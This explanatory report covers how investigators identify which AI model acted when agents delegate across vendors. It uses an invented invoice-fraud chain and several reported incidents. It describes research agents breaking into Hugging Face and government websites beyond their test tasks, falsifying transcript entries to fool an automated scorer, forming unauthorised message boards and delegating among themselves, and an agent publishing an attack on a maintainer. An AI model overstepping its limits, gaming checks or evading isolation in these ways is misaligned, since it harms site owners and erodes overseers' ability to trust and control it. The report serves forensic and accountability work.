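# Identifying which AI model acted when agents from several vendors delegate to one another

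## How delegation between agents hides the model that acted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and other software does it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order goods and pay bills. An agent often hands part of its job to another agent, which may come from a different company and run on another vendor's model. Engineers call this delegation, and the sequence of handoffs from a person's request to the final action is a delegation chain.

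When a chain of agents causes harm, investigators may need to know which model produced the harmful action so they can withdraw the model, warn its other users, repair a fault or decide who pays. This is often hard to find out because each company in the chain sees only its own part. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system broke into a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026, and the victim had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model behind them.

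### The parts of an agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model by itself keeps no memory between calls and stops after a single answer. It can write a request to use a tool, meaning a function outside the model such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer, but another program has to run the tool.

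That program is the harness. It assembles the model's input, calls the model, runs the tools the model requests, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. A model and a harness together make an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "scaffold" as another word for harness, while the Hugging Face glossary uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions that shape the model's behaviour. For an investigator, it is more useful to treat the harness as everything in the agent except the model. A product's name is weak evidence of which model it uses, because some coding agents work closely with their maker's own models but others accept any model the operator chooses. The same model can also behave very differently in two harnesses.

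An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Unlike a tool, a sub-agent has its own model and harness, so it can reason, use tools and call further sub-agents. Its caller does not need to know how it works inside, which is convenient for engineers but makes it harder to reconstruct events later. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that in a chain of three agents, the first has no contract with the third and cannot check its work directly, so it has to rely on the second agent's checks.

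Agents from different companies also need a common protocol. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes one, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations support. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card, a small file with its name, provider, skills and the addresses where other agents can reach it. The caller sends a message, typically gets back a task number, and follows the task through states such as "working" and "completed" until a result arrives. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller does not get its tools, memory, plan or model. The card has a version field, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines this as the version of the agent, and an operator could in principle change the underlying model without changing the version number.

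Another company may run a model gateway between the harness and the model. The gateway forwards each request to one of several models or providers, which keeps a service running when one provider is down. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a commercial gateway where the customer lists models in order of preference. If the first model returns an error, the gateway tries the next, which may come from another developer. By default, any error triggers the switch, including downtime, rate limits, a prompt too long for the model, and a refusal on moderation grounds. Moderation refusals matter in a case of harm because a request that one company's filter blocked then goes to a model that may lack that filter.

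Gateways make it necessary to distinguish the requested model, named in the request, from the served model, which produced the answer. OpenRouter returns the served model's name in a field of the response and bases the price on that model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, also has separate fields for the two names. Nobody can look up the served model months later unless some software has kept that field. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, keeps it for each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

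The model requested and the model that answers can differ even when a single developer handles the whole request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets a second Claude model answer when a safety filter declines a request to the first. In its example, a customer requests Claude Fable 5, the filter declines the request, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model and marks the handoff.

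If the filter interrupts a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the text the first has already produced. The stream's opening message still contains the first model's name, so a harness that records the name only from that message would misattribute the rest of the answer. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the second model with no handoff marker, although the response's model field and usage data still identify that model.

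### The invoice example

In an invented case, a retailer runs a purchasing agent bought from vendor A. The agent receives a $48,000 invoice that names a real supplier, but a fraudster sent it and listed their own bank account. The money leaves the retailer in six steps.

1. The purchasing agent, acting as orchestrator, sends the invoice to a supplier-checking agent that vendor B runs, and asks it to verify the invoice.
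2. Vendor B's harness writes a prompt and sends it to vendor C, a model gateway. The request names a model called Maple, with Rowan, from a different developer, as the fallback.
3. Maple's provider has hit its rate limit, so the gateway forwards the prompt to Rowan.
4. Rowan answers that the invoice matches a known supplier and is fit to pay. The gateway returns this text with Rowan's name in the model field.
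5. Vendor B's harness keeps the text, discards the field, and reports back that the task is complete and the invoice verified.
6. The purchasing agent's own model, Linden, requests a payment. The harness calls vendor D's payment tool, and vendor D transfers $48,000.

| Company | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The invoice, its own agent's steps, the verdict, the payment | The gateway, and any model behind the verdict |
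| Vendor A (purchasing agent) | Its own code, and any usage data the retailer shares | The check and the payment, unless the retailer shares them |
| Vendor B (supplier check) | The task, its own prompt, the text of the answer, its request for Maple | Rowan's part, since its harness discarded the name; the payment |
| Vendor C (gateway) | The prompt, the switch from Maple to Rowan, the answer | What the purchasing agent did with the verdict |
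| Vendor D (payment tool) | The amount, the receiving account, the credential | The check, and every model involved |
| Rowan's developer | A prompt and an answer on vendor C's account | The agents on either side, and the payment |

If asked which model checked the invoice, vendor B would name Maple in good faith, because its settings list Maple. Vendor C could correct the mistake, but it has no reason to think that this answer, out of all those it forwarded that day, did any harm. The retailer knows about the harm but has never heard of Rowan, the model that checked the invoice.

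### Five questions in "who did it?"

An investigator who asks who paid the false invoice is asking several things at once:

1. Which credential opened the payment tool?
2. Which agent instance acted?
3. Which model, in which version, produced the decision?
4. Who operated the agent?
5. Whose contribution caused the harm?

A credential is a secret, such as a key or a password, that a program presents to gain access. Suppose the retailer's treasurer opened the account with vendor D two years ago, and the retailer has since given the same key to the purchasing agent, a refunds agent and the payroll system. Vendor D's log then shows the treasurer's name, even though the treasurer was on holiday at the time of the action. In an article on delegation, the technology publisher O'Reilly says that a key grants access to a service without identifying who is using it, so the actions of three agents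 that share an account look alike in the logs. Delegation tokens are credentials intended to solve this problem by stating who is acting and for whom.

Once investigators know that the purchasing agent acted, they still have to find out which instance, or running copy, it was. A reader's comment under the Hugging Face glossary distinguishes the agent definition, a blueprint file, from the instances a computer starts from it. The retailer might have had four copies running that morning, with only the third handling the invoice. Investigators need that copy's transcript because it contains the model's input when it requested the payment.

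Which model acted depends on the decision in question. Rowan produced the false verdict, and Linden produced the request to pay. A model's name also doesn't always identify exactly what generated an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that weakened some answers about frontier AI development without telling the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard altered Fable 5 itself rather than switching to another model, through methods such as changed prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activity) or a small amount of extra training. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and, after protests, decided to make the safeguard visible. Under the original policy, two customers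 could both have correctly logged "Claude Fable 5" but received answers from differently altered systems.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Vendor A wrote the purchasing agent, but the retailer operated it. Vendor B operated the checking agent. Neither operator developed Maple, Rowan or Linden.

The cause of the payment is a separate question. Suppose the invoice had two pages, the bank account number was on the second, and a bug in vendor A's harness sent only the first to be checked. Rowan's verdict was then reasonable given what it received, and Maple would probably have returned the same one. Vendor A's bug let the payment through, although vendor A held no credential, operated no agent and trained no model. If Rowan had received both pages and missed the strange account number, the model's error would be the better explanation. The fraudster also contributed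 in either case, and several contributions can be causes at once.

With the bug in the story, the five answers are the treasurer's key, the third copy of the purchasing agent, Rowan (for the verdict), the retailer and vendor A. O'Reilly describes a similar outcome when a company's agents do not log the delegation chain and its compliance team can trace an action to a system but not to a decision.

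### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Companies in a dispute have reasons to slant their accounts of what happened, and files are easy to change afterward. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent in a chain pass back signed evidence of the work done by the agents below it. Such proposals rely on three cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Under the *hash function* definition from NIST, the US standards agency, an approved function should make it infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. Changing one digit of a bank account number therefore changes the hash of the invoice. If vendor B stored the hash of the file it received, anyone could later compare it with the hash of the retailer's two-page invoice, see that they differ,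 and conclude that vendor B had received something else. Hash functions can go out of date. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers showed a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) recounts.

A digital signature identifies who made it, which a hash alone does not. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, the signer's software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. In the scheme that IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes, anyone with the public key can recover the expected hash from the signature and compare it with a fresh hash of the message. If they match, the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signer cannot easily disown. Chen, Moody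 and colleagues call this non-repudiation in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

If vendor B signs the false statement "invoice verified by Maple", it cannot plausibly deny later that it made the claim. But the signature only ties the statement to a key, and a signed statement may be mistaken or the key stolen.

Signatures also do nothing to stop a company from deleting a record it would rather not have. An append-only log accepts new records only at the end and makes changes to old ones detectable. The usual construction is a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. For a log of four records, with H as the hash function:

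- h1 = H(record 1), and likewise h2, h3 and h4
- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- head = H(h12, h34)

The operator of the log signs the head and publishes it. If record 3 is vendor C's note that Rowan served the request, and vendor C later changes "Rowan" to "Maple", h3 changes, which changes h34 and then the head. To prove that the original note is in the log, vendor C supplies the note, h4 and h12. The investigator uses them to compute h3, h34 and the head, then compares the result with the published head. A proof needs four hashes for a log of 16 records and only about 27 for a log of 100 million, because the number of hashes grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of records. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. Google's Chrome browser relies on such logs when it checks certain website certificates, according to *Transparent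 Logs for Skeptical Clients*.

However, someone outside the company must have kept an old tree head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without one, the operator could alter a record, recompute the whole tree and leave nothing to compare it with. A dishonest operator could also show different logs to different clients, but it would have to maintain both versions indefinitely, and two clients who compared what they had stored would expose it. A log also can't restore a record that nobody wrote. In the invoice case, vendor B's harness discarded Rowan's name before it reached any of vendor B's logs.

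## Incidents in which investigators did not at first know the model

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

When Hugging Face published its first account of the July 2026 break-in, it knew that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its data-processing machines, and that the intruder had then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It had used AI agents to build a timeline from its log of the attack in hours instead of days. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It reconstructed them, at least in part, from logs that the intruding agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

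The attack appeared to run on a harness made for security research, but Hugging Face could not tell whether it used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. This is hard for a victim to determine because its servers receive a command, a network address and a credential, and the sender doesn't have to disclose which model wrote the command. The commands are text from the model, so they could be used for model fingerprinting, but Hugging Face did not report trying this.

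### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI, which had been running the agents, supplied the answer. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

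OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection on 20 July, when they compared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in files in an outside storage account that the agents had used as a staging area. Hugging Face replied that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server that supplies software packages to agents. OpenAI announced the link the next day.

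The matching credentials were much weaker evidence than the matching server name and storage account. Two intruders can hold the same stolen credential, and OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use that server name or storage account. The identification required information from both companies, because Hugging Face had traces of the break-in and OpenAI knew which agents it had been running.

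OpenAI had seen related behaviour two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led its responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the package server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

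### The shares of the two models

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Customers who had read only the first statement could reasonably have thought that the model mainly responsible was about to go on sale.

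In its August report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the internal model, which it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. One agent running on that model carried out the main confirmed chain of compromise, from reading files on Hugging Face's machines to retrieving private data. OpenAI also describes four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol that acted against Hugging Face. One tested exposed credentials and created a repository. A second took an attack that agents had already worked out and repeated it on a different machine, but failed to get wider access. A third copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows from a dataset of model evaluations.

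OpenAI gives no percentages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Each model's share of the harm may be quite different from its share of the agents. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, so 5% is about 35 agents, most of which may have done little. But one GPT-5.6 Sol agent republished a private dataset, and the dataset's owner has a complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol however small that model's share of the attack.

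On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents running a third model, also internal to OpenAI, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI says this activity was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. An investigator with only the server's log would have seen valid administrator access resume and could easily have blamed the model that had it before.

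### Shared credentials and self-chosen names

Credentials are usually an investigator's first lead, but here they could mislead because, until early July, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credential for the package server. The retailer in the invoice example similarly gave several systems the treasurer's key. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage.

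The agents then shared other credentials. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside the package server. An agent that used one of these would have appeared in Hugging Face's records as a real customer uninvolved in the attack. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that read the ten protected rows also used a credential from the board. In such cases at least two agents may have contributed, one by obtaining the credential and another by using it, but the victim's log contains only one login. OpenAI could tell their contributions apart because it had a transcript of each agent's run.

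The agents also delegated work to one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments over the message board, about a tenth of all assignments sent there while it was active. Nobody had appointed it as an orchestrator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. This delegation makes it harder to say on whose behalf a given agent acted, because OpenAI had told each one to solve its own test task, but many were carrying out another agent's plan.

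The agents' names were little help to the investigators. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The name of the agent that founded the message board began the same way, because both agents had taken that part from the same test task. A self-chosen name can make a conversation easier to follow, but nothing ties it to one running copy of an agent, let alone to a model.

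### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine and agreed to seven questions, including which models had taken part. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

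The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. They reassembled the roughly 1.2 million entries in the copy into more than 70,000 messages and files. To attribute a message, they looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote it. They tested their coverage by searching for the action behind each of 100 randomly drawn messages, and estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, so they estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of that activity.

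They did not have this coverage at the start. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that helped in other ways, such as by assigning work. The larger set came from a simpler search for every agent that had accessed the main message board.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. Small errors may remain, and they matter when several agents did nearly the same thing and an investigator wants to know which did it first.

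The three investigators could not read all the material themselves in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They report that one of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it drew up a figure, and that another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third gave a misleadingly mild account of a plainly deceptive act by an attacking agent. The investigators noticed no deliberate lie, but say they might not have detected one.

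Hugging Face avoided this conflict by accident. It analysed its log on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, because commercial providers' safety filters had blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. An inquiry can plan for the same separation. Errors in the reading probably affect the 95% and 5% figures less than other findings, because those figures appear to rest on OpenAI's sorting of the transcripts by model, which the inquiry could not independently check.

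### Transcripts with false entries

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. In at least 96 of them, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that an agent had run one command while appearing to run another. According to their reasoning text, the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating, and they were looking for ways to fool it. In the cases examined, the agents were not trying to fool human investigators. All the successful falsifications found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the founder of the message board.

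A transcript records what the model wrote and how the tools responded, and these entries made the record of the tools' responses unreliable. The inquiry did not find that the agents were interested in altering their reasoning text, where they often discussed the falsification openly. Such a transcript can therefore still be good evidence of which model was running and what it was trying to do, even if its account of what happened on the machine can't be trusted.

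Signatures and append-only logs would not have caught these entries, because they were false when written, but would have helped with the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the package server, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing a message, but could not rule it out. If the board had been an append-only log and an outsider had kept its tree head from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had since changed the entries made by that date.

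A more useful check on a falsified transcript is a second record that the agent could not reach. If a victim's server ran a command and the agent's transcript contains a different one, the mismatch reveals the falsification. The check works only if the two records are independent, and Hugging Face's reconstruction relied at least partly on logs the intruder had left. Many transcripts had also lost some recent history because the agents' computing environments had reset, which can happen without any attempt to hide something.

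### One vendor's models

The Hugging Face intrusion involved agents from only one vendor. OpenAI made both models, ran the agents and kept their transcripts. Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it could identify the model behind each mostly by looking it up.

In the invoice example, nobody could do that, because each company holds only its own part of the record. Someone would have to connect the parts by matching the text or times in different companies' records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July. That match depended on both companies having kept something distinctive and on one of them getting in touch. If any of the five companies in the chain deletes its records early, it may be impossible to connect the parts. Investigators in an inquiry like METR's would need to negotiate access with each company separately.

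The other difficulties do not depend on who made the models. Agents from different vendors can share a credential, choose misleading names, delegate work without authority and write false log entries. These problems are harder to investigate when a chain includes agents from several vendors, because no single company has all the transcripts needed to check what happened.

### Clues on a German wiki

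Researchers with no access to OpenAI have also attributed agent activity to the company, using what agents left on public websites. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. In May and June 2026, the agents used the wiki to share answers to timed research questions.

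TechSpot lists four clues that pointed to OpenAI, and *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, adds detail on several. A clue is evidence for OpenAI only if it would be less likely to appear if another company had run the agents.

| Clue | What it supports | Who else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| About half the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Something in the agents' instructions or training connected them with OpenAI | Anyone able to edit the wiki |
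| Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | The operator used Azure, as OpenAI sometimes does | Any Azure customer |
| Some page requests came from ChatGPT | Someone was using an OpenAI product | Any ChatGPT user |
| Visitors came from OpenAI's own network addresses | Someone at OpenAI took an interest in the wiki | Nobody without access to that network, though staff might look at another company's agents |

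The order of events is better evidence than any row of the table. Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents had edited the wiki on 26 of 30 days by the time addresses related to OpenAI first visited it, on 21 June. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. It looks as though someone at OpenAI saw the wiki and switched the agents off. The site's moderator, who had been deleting the agents' pages since at least 19 June, might instead have made the wiki useless to them, but the agents had responded to the deletions by making backup pages.

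On 5 September, a day after the findings appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The clues had led to the right company but could not have led to a model, because a network address or a cloud account can at best identify an operator. In this case, OpenAI was both the operator and the developer. If a customer of OpenAI had run the agents, the names and the ChatGPT requests might have looked much the same, and the conclusion would have been wrong.

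### Shared targets, tactics and timing

Once a vendor has confirmed one case, investigators can compare others with it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They searched the public records of urlquery.net, which opens links in a browser and reports what it finds, and collected tens of thousands of queries that appeared to come from agents looking for statistics. The queries included three apparently unsuccessful attempts to break into data sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data platform Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

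Cable and colleagues tie the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents on the German wiki by shared targets, tactics and timing. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a message of 21 June in which an agent on the wiki asked for exact prescription figures from the Australian institute. The attempts on the institute's site took place on 20 and 21 June, and few of the many people who use Australian health statistics would be after the same obscure table on the same two days. Cable and colleagues also found that use of a technique common in the scanning service's records fell sharply on the day activity on the wiki stopped, as would happen if one operator had stopped its agents.

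Cable and colleagues do not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the wiki agents, and they are less confident that some cruder queries from November 2025 came from the same agents. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with what they found, which supports their method well but does not confirm every attempt on their list.

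Attribution by comparison also has a weakness, because each new case depends on the links before it. If an investigator is 90% sure that an attempt came from the wiki agents, and 90% sure that the wiki agents were OpenAI's, the probability that the attempt came from OpenAI's agents is about 81%, counting only that route. OpenAI's confirmation was so valuable because it removed the doubt from the second link. Later reports can also misstate links. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, connects the Australian and Data USA attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Cable and colleagues had connected those attempts to the wiki agents, which Von Arx and colleagues think were probably a different group.

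Majid and colleagues, at the firm Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours investigating the same activity using only public data. They started from reports that the agents were OpenAI's, so their work is better evidence of what the agents did than of who ran them. They found that the agents had sent requests to test versions of several organisations' websites. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. The agents had also reached many sites through public web services, so a site's log may contain the service's address but nothing about the agent's operator.

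### A benchmark question and a tag

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*) found copies of the requests in a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to fetch the pages, and worked out what the agents were looking for.

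The requests contained codes for a school year, a measure and a state. The codes matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The question asks which of four US states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment in 2017–2018. Hardly anyone would look up that combination for another reason, so the match is strong evidence that the agents were working on this question. Because Google has published the questions, any developer can train or test a model on them, so the match is only weak evidence of who operated the agents.

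More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", an obvious abbreviation of OpenAI. Of these tagged requests, 99.6% used the codes from the benchmark question, which shows that the tag and the question belong to the same activity. It doesn't show that OpenAI ran that activity, because anyone can add such a tag to a web address. In the example that Cable and colleagues published, the digits after "oai" are a timestamp from 17 seconds before the archive made its copy, so a program probably generated the tag as it sent each request.

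The date makes a hoax unlikely, because in June no public report had yet accused OpenAI's agents of anything like this, and an impostor would have had little reason to plant the company's initials in an obscure archive. An innocent mistake remains possible, since an OpenAI customer's agent, or another developer's agent that was wrong about its origin, might have used the same letters. The tag is most useful as a lead for OpenAI, which could search its records for the same digits.

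### Cases without a name

In the same report, Cable and colleagues describe 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, made on 28 May and 9 June by agents searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attacks instead of ordinary queries. The activity resembled other activity from around the same time that the researchers attribute to OpenAI. In both cases, agents used the same Portuguese archive, looked for similarly obscure facts and probed for weaknesses in a similar way. The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian case to OpenAI. They were right to be cautious, because these similarities are general habits, which are less specific than a shared question or a tag.

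Volunteers have found many more such traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group that had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, most of which nobody had traced to a company. One member had given the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. This search is a good way to find new sites, but because it selects sites that resemble the wiki data, the resemblance isn't further evidence that the same agents were there. Anyone can also copy the style now that the wiki data is public.

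Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists two cases from October 2026 as "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents searched historical newspapers through the same scanning service that appears in the Australian case. In the other, agents used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a benchmark question, once splitting their code across 42 web addresses. Both cases resemble what OpenAI's agents did in the spring.

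The resemblance is not enough to identify the developer. Another entry on the page reports that models from three other developers (MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5) tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs, with no proven success. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. The more developers' agents behave this way, the weaker the behaviour is as evidence of which developer's agents were responsible.

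## Incidents that involved products from several vendors

The Hugging Face intrusion involved only one vendor's models. When an action passes through several companies' products, one of three problems may keep investigators from getting a full answer. There may be no record of which model acted, or no one may be willing to produce it. The records may be split between companies. Or everyone may agree on which model acted, but the companies may dispute what caused the harm.

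Each problem needs a different remedy. Nobody can create a missing record after the event, but companies can pool records that are split between them, either by choice or because a court orders it. A dispute about the cause can continue even when everyone has all the records. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved these problems in different combinations.

| Incident | Products involved | Questions left open | Main reason |
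|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | OpenClaw, GitHub, models from several providers | The model, the operator's identity, the cause | Nobody has produced a record |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Drift, GitHub, Salesforce, Google Workspace | The thief's identity | Several companies held parts of the record |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Claude, OpenAI's models, the agencies' systems | The attacker's identity, the version of Claude, OpenAI's share | Split records and conflicting accounts |
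| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6, Railway | The cause | The parties blame different things |

### An agent with models from several providers

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. When Shambaugh first described this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog, he did not know who ran the agent.

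He did know that it used OpenClaw, a harness that anyone can install, but this hardly narrowed down the possible models. OpenClaw's *Model providers* covers models from many companies and models that run on the operator's own computer.

The best public record of the agent's activity was on GitHub, the code-hosting site where it worked. Shambaugh collected this data and reported on The Shamblog that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Hardly any person could keep up such a schedule, so it is good evidence that software did the posting. But an operator needs only a few seconds to tell an agent to write an attack, and that message would leave no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also looked at when the agent was most active, but he thought the pattern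 mostly reflected the habits of American users, because the agent was often replying to other people.

About six days after the post, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts on The Shamblog that the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did. Any complete record would have been on the operator's machine. The operator released the agent's personality file but no activity log, and did not name the model that wrote the post.

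The post is public and GitHub's data include the time it appeared, so a provider that had kept its models' outputs might still have identified the model by searching them for the same sentences. Somebody would have had to persuade each provider to search before it deleted the outputs, and the search would have found nothing if the model was running on the operator's own computer.

Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. The operator did publish on the agent's blog, which is evidence that they controlled the blog, but not of who they are or whether the rest of their story is true. The most important part of the statement is also unclear. The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post in advance, but writes between these two denials, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably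 left out a "not", since the rest of the statement describes very short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". A log of those messages would have removed the doubt.

The personality file, which OpenClaw calls a soul document, contained instructions such as "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. OpenClaw's default version includes text inviting the agent to edit the file, so one provider's model may have added the line and another provider's model may have followed it when writing the post. If so, identifying the model that wrote the post would not fully explain the incident. Investigators would also need the file's edit history, which Shambaugh asked for.

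Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one or prompting a chatbot by hand. These are one person's estimates, but they show how little anyone could determine from the GitHub data.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that customers can connect to their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep sales records. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a credential that lets Drift act in a customer's Salesforce account without the password. An intruder stole these tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially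 affected organisations.

Investigators did not have to identify a model here, because they attributed the theft to an intruder who used Drift's tokens rather than to a decision by Drift's chat agent. But a customer who saw only that the data was exported with a Drift token could have concluded that Drift's AI had malfunctioned. The same mistake is possible with any agent whose credentials are stolen.

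The evidence of the theft was spread over several companies. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* traces the leak to a GitHub breach well before anything happened at Salesforce. Mandiant, a security firm hired by Salesloft, found that the intruder had scouted Salesloft's core systems but had not breached them. The first reports covered only Salesforce accounts, but Wiz, a cloud security company, notes that investigators later found that the intruder had also entered a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, using tokens from Drift's email integration. A Salesforce customer could not have found the mailbox access in its Salesforce records. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft each had to revoke tokens to cut off access.

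Nobody has publicly tied the theft to a named person. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6395, a label for a set of related activity. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, but ThaiCERT reported that the claim was unverified.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

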